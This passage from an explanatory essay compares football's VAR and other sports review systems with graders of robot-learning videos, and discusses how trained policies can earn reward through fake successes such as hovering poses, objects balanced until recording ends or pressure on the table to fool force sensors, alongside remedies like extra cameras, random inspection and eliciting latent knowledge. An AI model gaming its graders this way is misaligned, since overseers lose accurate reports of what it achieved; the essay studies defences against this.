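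LAOLA1's *Schiri-Chef über VAR-Fehler* (2026) reports that Howard Webb, who runs Pro Ref, admitted the mistake on the league's own programme. *Webb reveals real reason for Haaland goal decision* (Oldham, 2026) attributes it to "tunnel vision". City won 1–0. Without the review, the assistant's flag would have led to the correct outcome, but for the wrong reason.

The officials could see Fernandez, so another camera would not have helped. They had an exact answer to the question the flag had raised, and stopped there. The league says that after review it got every factual offside right in the part of 2024/25 it had analysed by February. Yet one of the four wrong interventions Scholes listed for the same period was an offside decision against Nottingham Forest's Chris Wood. Both claims can be true only if the Wood decision, like the one in the derby, depended on judgement rather than position.

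### What a review costs in time

Published figures differ on how long VARs delay matches. In February 2025, the Premier League gave an average of 40 seconds per match for the first 25 rounds of 2024/25. The Newcastle United Supporters Trust's *FSA x ProRef Meeting at Premier League HQ 26th October 2026* (2026) reports a figure from a meeting with the league, an average of 28 seconds for that season, but doesn't say whether this is per match.

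| Season | Delay per match | Supporters' figure, unit not given |
|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | 64–65 seconds | – |
| 2024/25 | 40 seconds (first 25 rounds) | 28 seconds |
| 2025/26 | 47 seconds | 38 seconds |
| 2026/27 | – | 37 seconds (to October) |

The two 2024/25 figures can't both be averages per match. If the delay averaged 40 seconds over 25 rounds and 28 seconds over all 38, it must have averaged about 5 seconds in the last 13, which isn't believable. The supporters' figures probably measure something else, perhaps the average length of a check. The league's 40 seconds is the better figure for delay per match, though it covers only about two-thirds of the season. Both columns show the delay rising in 2025/26.

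The average delay was 47 seconds per match, but VARs changed a decision in only about one match in four, so many matches probably had little delay and a few had a lot. The trust asked for the share of reviews that take more than 60 seconds, which the league doesn't publish. Over 380 matches, the delays add up to almost five hours, or just under three minutes for each of the 102 decisions that VARs correctly changed, including time spent on checks that changed nothing.

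Baseball's challenge system adds more time per game than VAR but corrects far more calls, so it adds only about half a minute per overturned call. Nobody has to decide whether the umpire's error was obvious. Baseball's overturn rate is much lower because players challenge after seeing the pitch once, whereas a VAR watches the replays before recommending a change, so referees almost always accept.

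Cricket's rule for close calls has a measurable margin, based on how much of the ball would have hit the wicket. Football's closest equivalent is the Premier League's thicker offside lines, which give attackers the benefit of the doubt when the gap is very small, as with a Newcastle goal against Tottenham this season. Football has no such margin for the force of a tackle, so VARs have to judge both the tackle and how obvious the referee's mistake was.

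Faster measurement removes only part of the delay. Scholes expected semi-automated offside technology to save time without improving accuracy, and the league still lets VARs draw lines by hand when several players block the view of the ball. At the October meeting, the league opposed a 30-second limit on reviews, partly because some decisions require checking many angles. Supporters seem to mind the waiting more than the mistakes. In the trust's summer survey, 95% of respondents were dissatisfied with how long decisions take and 67% with their accuracy. People who answer such surveys tend to have strong views, but YouGov's *Premier League fans still say VAR is working badly* also found that 59% of fans thought VAR had worked badly.

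### Do players adapt to the cameras?

Footballers have a reason to influence what officials see. The league's handbook requires a yellow card for simulation, which includes pretending to have been fouled and obviously exaggerating slight contact. A dive that wins a penalty is a kind of false success, because the reward depends on the official believing in a foul that didn't happen.

VARs check every penalty but not ordinary free kicks. If players adapt to review, diving should fall in the penalty area and change less elsewhere. Comparing the two areas would be more informative than counting dives before and after 2019, because referees and rules changed over the same years. Penalty counts, for example, can fall without defenders behaving any better. Referees awarded 52 penalties in the first part of 2024/25, down from 66 at the same stage a year earlier, and the league attributes the drop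 to a more lenient interpretation of handball.

There is better evidence that players' reactions still influence officials who have replays. In 2025/26, Newcastle's Dan Burn stood on the foot of Brentford's Dango Ouattara, who threw himself to the ground. The referee booked Ouattara for simulation, and his reaction led the VAR not to intervene. The panel unanimously thought Burn had fouled him. In another match, Arsenal's William Saliba kicked Everton's Thierno Barry, and two panellists opposed a penalty partly because Barry reacted late. A player who has been fouled therefore has reason to make the foul visible, but not to exaggerate it. Making it visible resembles what Lang and colleagues call overjustification, at least when an attacker gives up a chance to score by going down.

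Holding in the penalty area is the most likely example in the panel's records of players adapting to VAR. Holding featured in one of the 11 missed interventions in the first half of 2025/26 and five of the nine in the second half. Defenders may have noticed that VARs rarely punished it and started doing it more. But the panel may also have become stricter, and with so few cases the increase could be chance.

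For 2026/27 the league told referees and VARs to punish clear holding, and it briefs players before each season on what officials will allow. It also extended review to some offences that attackers commit before a corner or free kick. If defenders had been taking advantage of a lenient threshold, they should now hold opponents less. Penalties for holding may still rise at first because referees are stricter. Only a count of holding from the footage, using the same definition in both seasons, could show whether players had changed their behaviour.

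## Which changes to recording and grading reduce the risk?

Extra cameras and replays help football officials correct many mistakes, but they can't show what no camera recorded, and officials still overlook things in good footage. Graders of robot recordings face both problems. Most evidence about remedies is indirect, because few teams have trained a policy on grades from improved recordings and then checked what the policy actually did. Teams have usually measured how well graders score existing videos, or how much better a robot performs with an extra sensor.

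### Changes to the picture

Depth cues are the easiest change. Adding OpenAI's white lines takes almost no work in a simulator, and on a real table someone could tape down a grid or place a lamp so that the gripper casts a clear shadow. These cues help only with judging distance, so a policy could still pass by stopping at the right depth without closing its fingers.

A second camera about 90 degrees from the first can show a gap in depth and often a contact that the hand hides from the front. The gain depends on how the grader combines the views. Tu and colleagues used an unmodified Robometer to score 30 executions of a cube-lifting task. Its scores from the best camera had a correlation of 0.79 with progress. Averaging in the worst camera cut this to 0.43, and averaging all five cameras gave 0.50. Weighting cameras by how clearly they showed the scene wasn't reliable either, and did worse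 than equal weights on a peg-insertion task (0.65 against 0.74).

These changes require more footage per execution and, for methods like Tu and colleagues', a calibration that someone has to repeat whenever a camera moves. A policy can still pass if its gripper hides the contact from both sides. And as long as genuine attempts rarely succeed, faking may still score better on average, even if a camera exposes most fakes.

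Moving a single camera between trials gives some of the same protection without lengthening the footage. Suppose a hand hovers 5 cm in front of an object, and the grader needs to see a shift of 9 mm, or two pixels in the earlier 224-pixel picture. If software picks a random camera angle within 60 degrees either side of the position the pose was lined up for, the gap shows at every angle beyond about 10 degrees, and so in 83% of clips. That is enough to favour honest attempts once they succeed more than 17% of the time. But the policy must not know the camera's position in advance, or it can line up the pose with each new one. It would know the position if it steered by images from the grading camera.

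Some random camera positions will give a poor view, but the resulting errors are closer to random and average out with more data, whereas errors from a fixed camera keep favouring the same pose. Automated graders must also handle unfamiliar angles. On the cube task, giving the grader the camera's position and direction reduced Tu and colleagues' single-camera error by 14–27%.

Recording for a few seconds after the robot lets go exposes results that don't last. Liang and colleagues found that the robot lost progress at least once in over half of the real executions they annotated. In one, the robot was putting books back when it knocked over the shelf after 19.6 seconds. Five of the nine graders shown lowered their scores, but two ended with higher scores than before the fall, so longer footage helps only if the grader takes the later failure into account.

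Recording for three more seconds after a 20-second execution adds 15% to the robot's time and the grader's. The arm should withdraw before those extra seconds, since it may be holding the object up. A policy could still learn to balance an object just until the recording ends, which is a reason to vary the stopping time.

To detect a small gap, the grader needs more pixels where the parts meet. Software can use the robot's joint readings to locate the gripper and crop a 20 cm square around it from high-definition video. If the crop is 224 pixels across, each pixel covers 0.9 mm, compared with 4.5 mm without the crop, and a 3 mm gap spans more than three pixels. The grader still needs the wide picture, because a close-up may not show which drawer the robot opened. If the close-up comes from a wrist camera, the policy also controls where the camera points.

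### Evidence from other sensors

*Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026), from Toyota Research Institute, compared wrist cameras with touch sensors on three tasks that depend on contact, keeping the demonstrations, policy design and training settings fixed. Adding wrist cameras raised the success rate by 18–28 percentage points, while adding touch sensors to the fingers instead raised it by 32–60 points. These figures measure how well the robot did the task, and grading might benefit less, but they suggest that touch sensors record things the cameras miss.

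*When Does Touch Matter?* (2026) describes a case closer to grading, in which a policy that used only cameras kept touching its target and then lifting without it. The researchers started a second policy, which had touch and force sensors, from the point where the first had ended. The second policy rejected the weak contact before lifting, gripped again and succeeded. For robots that pick things up by suction, *Cortex 2.0* (2026) notes that vacuum pressure shows how reliable the hold is when a camera can't.

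Contact alone is weak evidence of a successful grasp. In *TacPrint* (2026), a robot that closed its gripper as soon as a fingertip sensor registered contact succeeded in 15 of 40 trials, including only 4 of the 20 in which it had touched the object near an edge. With a detailed map of the contact, it succeeded in 35 of 40. A grader that treated any contact as proof of a grasp would probably have passed many of the failures. According to *Physical AI* (2026), force sensors in the wrist measure the total load but don't show which finger carries it.

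A policy trained on a force reading could also earn its reward by pressing on the table or squeezing its own fingers together. Faking several readings at once is harder. If the gripper has stopped closing at the width of the cup and the wrist is carrying the cup's weight, the robot is probably holding the cup.

For many tasks, the most direct evidence of success is the object's final position, which worked well as a reward in the drawer experiment. But someone has to write the reward rule correctly. Luo and colleagues also tried giving no reward whenever the robot moved an object the instruction hadn't named, and this failed because successful attempts nudged the other drawers too.

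A simulator gives an object's exact position, but Wan and colleagues point out that a real robot has to estimate it. A switch inside a drawer or a scale under a cup would check the result without a camera, but each task would need its own sensor. Such a sensor would also miss a vase that the arm hit on the way, as would footage of only the end state.

### When a grader can't tell

The graders in Liang and colleagues' test had no "can't tell" answer. The paper mentions one model, ProgressLM, that can reply "unanswerable", but it does so when a video doesn't match a reference demonstration, which is a different problem.

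Adding a "can't tell" answer doesn't by itself remove the incentive to fake. If graders choose it for every clip that could show either a grasp or a pose, and developers give it a fixed score, the AI still gains by posing whenever that score is higher than the score for a visible miss. If developers discard those clips instead, the reward model has to extrapolate from others.

A "can't tell" answer is useful when it leads someone to check another camera angle or visit the table. The amount of extra work depends on how often graders give that answer, which could be for about a third of single views if Liang and colleagues' collection is typical. Allowing the answer doesn't help when a grader is wrongly sure, for example because a pose looks like success.

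### Inspecting a random sample

In random inspection, someone checks the actual outcome of a random share of executions, for instance by tugging on the object, whether or not the grader has doubts about the clip.

Inspecting a small sample of executions is a weak deterrent to faking. Suppose graders always accept fake grasps, a real grasp is worth 1, and inspectors check 5% of executions. By the earlier formula, the penalty for an exposed fake must exceed 7 when honest attempts succeed 60% of the time, and 17 when they succeed 10% of the time. Such rare, large penalties would probably make training erratic. Developers must also apply the penalty to the inspected execution. If they only add the result to the reward model's training data, and real and fake grasps look the same, the reward model will lower its score for both.

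Inspection works better for detecting that false successes occur. If 5% of approved clips are false successes, checking 50 approved clips at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one. If 1% are, the chance is 39%. Developers who find one can look for a camera position or sensor that exposes it. The sample also helps to correct the overall success rate. Wan and colleagues describe SureSim, which runs a few trials both in simulation and on a real robot, then shifts the simulated estimate by the average difference between the two. The same correction would work with clip grades in place of simulated results and inspections in place of real trials.

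How much to spend on inspection depends on the budget. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) set hypothetical prices of $1 for a correct label and $0.10 for an unreliable one. The unreliable labels came from a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the unreliable labels first and the correct ones second, then tested it on sorting text into two categories.

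| Budget | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

Even when 90% of the labels were cheap ones, slightly more than half of the $257 went on the correct labels, of which there were about 135. Mallen and Belrose also tried buying correct labels for the examples the model was least confident about. This gave 79% instead of 77% at the same budget, a difference that could be due to chance. It would be a risky way to choose robot clips for inspection, because a good fake gets a confident grade and so would not be picked.

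Lang and colleagues cite this work when they suggest mixing high-effort full views with low-effort partial ones. The proportions may not transfer to robots, because nothing in the text experiments was learning to exploit errors in the low-effort labels. A policy trained on low-effort verdicts would learn to exploit their errors, so robot developers probably need a larger share of full views.

### A worked budget

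Suppose a team has the time to grade 1,000 clips from one camera at 20 seconds each, about five and a half hours. The following assumptions are invented:

- A clip with three views takes 40 seconds to grade, and a physical check takes three minutes.
- The policy poses in 20% of its executions. The other 80% are honest attempts, of which 37.5% succeed and the rest visibly fail.
- Graders approve every real success. They approve 90% of poses from one view and 20% from three views.
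- A physical check is always right, and a pose it exposes scores 0.

| Plan | Clips | Physical checks | Real successes approved | Poses approved | Average score of a pose | Average score of an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One view | 1,000 | 0 | 300 | 180 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| One view, 5% checked | 690 | 34 | 207 | 118 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| Three views, 5% checked | 408 | 20 | 122 | 16 | 0.19 | 0.38 |

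The first plan produces the most data but creates the wrong incentive. It also overestimates the success rate at 48%, plus or minus about three points, when the true rate is 30%. Grading another 1,000 clips would narrow that margin but would not correct the overestimate.

In the second plan, the 34 checks would almost certainly reveal the problem, but posing still earns more than twice as much reward as trying. Only the third plan makes trying more rewarding than posing, and it uses fewer than half the clips. Trying would remain more rewarding as long as graders approved less than about 39% of poses seen from three views.

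Three views aren't enough early in training. If honest attempts succeed only 10% of the time, a pose scores 0.19 on average, while an honest attempt scores 0.10. A penalty of a little over 0.11 for each exposed pose would make honest attempts score higher. This small penalty is enough because the views and checks together expose 81% of poses.

The third plan's 20 checks work better on approved clips, because a fake earns the policy a reward only if the graders approve it. The chance of finding an approved fake is 56% if the checks are spread over all clips and 92% if they cover a random sample of the approved ones. The comparison leaves out the price of the extra cameras and the time to calibrate them. It also assumes that three views expose most poses, which isn't true if the gripper hides the contact from every side.

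### Correcting for beliefs, or asking the system

Two other proposals leave the recording unchanged. One is the correction for the grader's beliefs described earlier. It could in principle deal with both missing and misread evidence, but it requires access to the true state during training and can leave the grader's goals ambiguous.

Lang and Forré suggest how developers might build such a model. One copy of a large AI model would process the full execution, and another would imitate the grader using only what the grader saw. Developers could prompt the second copy to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version that might miss the same things as the grader. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, because a model told to answer like a person may still represent the truth internally. If the software wrongly concluded that the grader had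 noticed the hovering hand, it would treat the grader's approval as approval of hovering.

The other proposal is to ask the system what happened, since a robot's force and joint readings may show that its gripper is empty when the camera doesn't. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center published a report by Paul Christiano and colleagues on why this is difficult, a problem they named *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). In their example, an AI system guards a diamond, and a thief may have taken it and hacked the camera so that the diamond still appears safe. The system might represent the theft internally, so developers could train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions about the diamond. They would have to train it on cases where people know the answer, and two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. *Prizes for ELK proposals* calls one "direct translation",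 which reports what the system's own model of the world contains, and the other the "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the camera. The two agree whenever the person is right, but when the thief has hacked the camera, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

ARC's *ELK prize results* describe one proposal to reward reporters whose answers change with what is really happening, even when the picture stays the same. But a reporter might earn that reward by changing its answers for irrelevant reasons. For a robot, physical inspections could supply training cases in which the camera misleads people. The reporter might then learn to predict what an inspector would find, and give wrong answers about any trick that inspectors also miss. Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved in 2024.

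### What carries over from sport

Robot developers could copy several practices from sports organisations. Tennis technicians calibrate the line-calling cameras before a tournament, and the sport's governing body tests the system against an independent instrument. When the residual error is published, anyone can estimate how often a call 1 mm from the line is wrong. Robot benchmarks rarely provide enough information for such an estimate. Wan and colleagues found that these benchmarks report a policy's success rate far more often than the error rate of the check behind it. One exception is Provael, a security-testing tool that prints its check's false-alarm rate beside every result (2 in 50 on the one policy measured so far).

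Football and cricket also state how certain a reviewer must be to change a decision. A robot team could likewise publish its rule for doubtful clips. Baseball's challenges direct review time to calls that somebody has a reason to dispute. In robot grading, a force sensor reading that conflicts with the video could trigger a review. Disagreement from another grader who watched the same footage could also trigger one, but would be weaker grounds for it.

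One argument against comparing AI grading with sports officiating is that some sports decisions involve more definite questions. A line call concerns one ball and a line whose position technicians can measure, whereas "clean the table" sets no measurable boundary between success and failure. Football's tackle decisions are also less definite than line calls, and even its review panel sometimes splits over them.

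Players also have far fewer chances to find a weakness in the cameras. The Premier League plays 380 matches a season, while a single training run in the drawer experiment used 5,040 executions. After each round of training, the algorithm shifted the policy towards whatever had scored well. Footballers may adapt too, but more slowly, and the league can change its instructions between seasons.

A grader's published error figures may no longer hold once a policy is trained on its scores. Wan and colleagues describe a standard way to attach a margin to a prediction. The tester measures the errors on cases with known outcomes and takes the 95th percentile as the margin, which should then cover the truth in 95% of later cases. This works only if the later cases come from the same pool as the test cases. Training breaks that condition because it makes the executions that the grader overrates more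 common. Hawk-Eye is less exposed to this problem, since tennis players have little chance of learning to hit the balls that it mismeasures by 3 mm.

How well sport's methods transfer therefore depends largely on what developers do with the grader's verdict. If they are comparing finished policies or selecting good recordings, nothing has been searching for the grader's mistakes, and Wan and colleagues expect errors to average out. Sport's methods should transfer well in these cases, and best to a factory cell where a robot inserts the same part under the same fixed cameras all day. If the verdict is a training reward, a single kind of fake that the grader accepts can make the score useless. An error rate measured before training is then a poor guide to the trained policy, and someone has to measure it again on that policy's own executions, using evidence that the grader didn't have.
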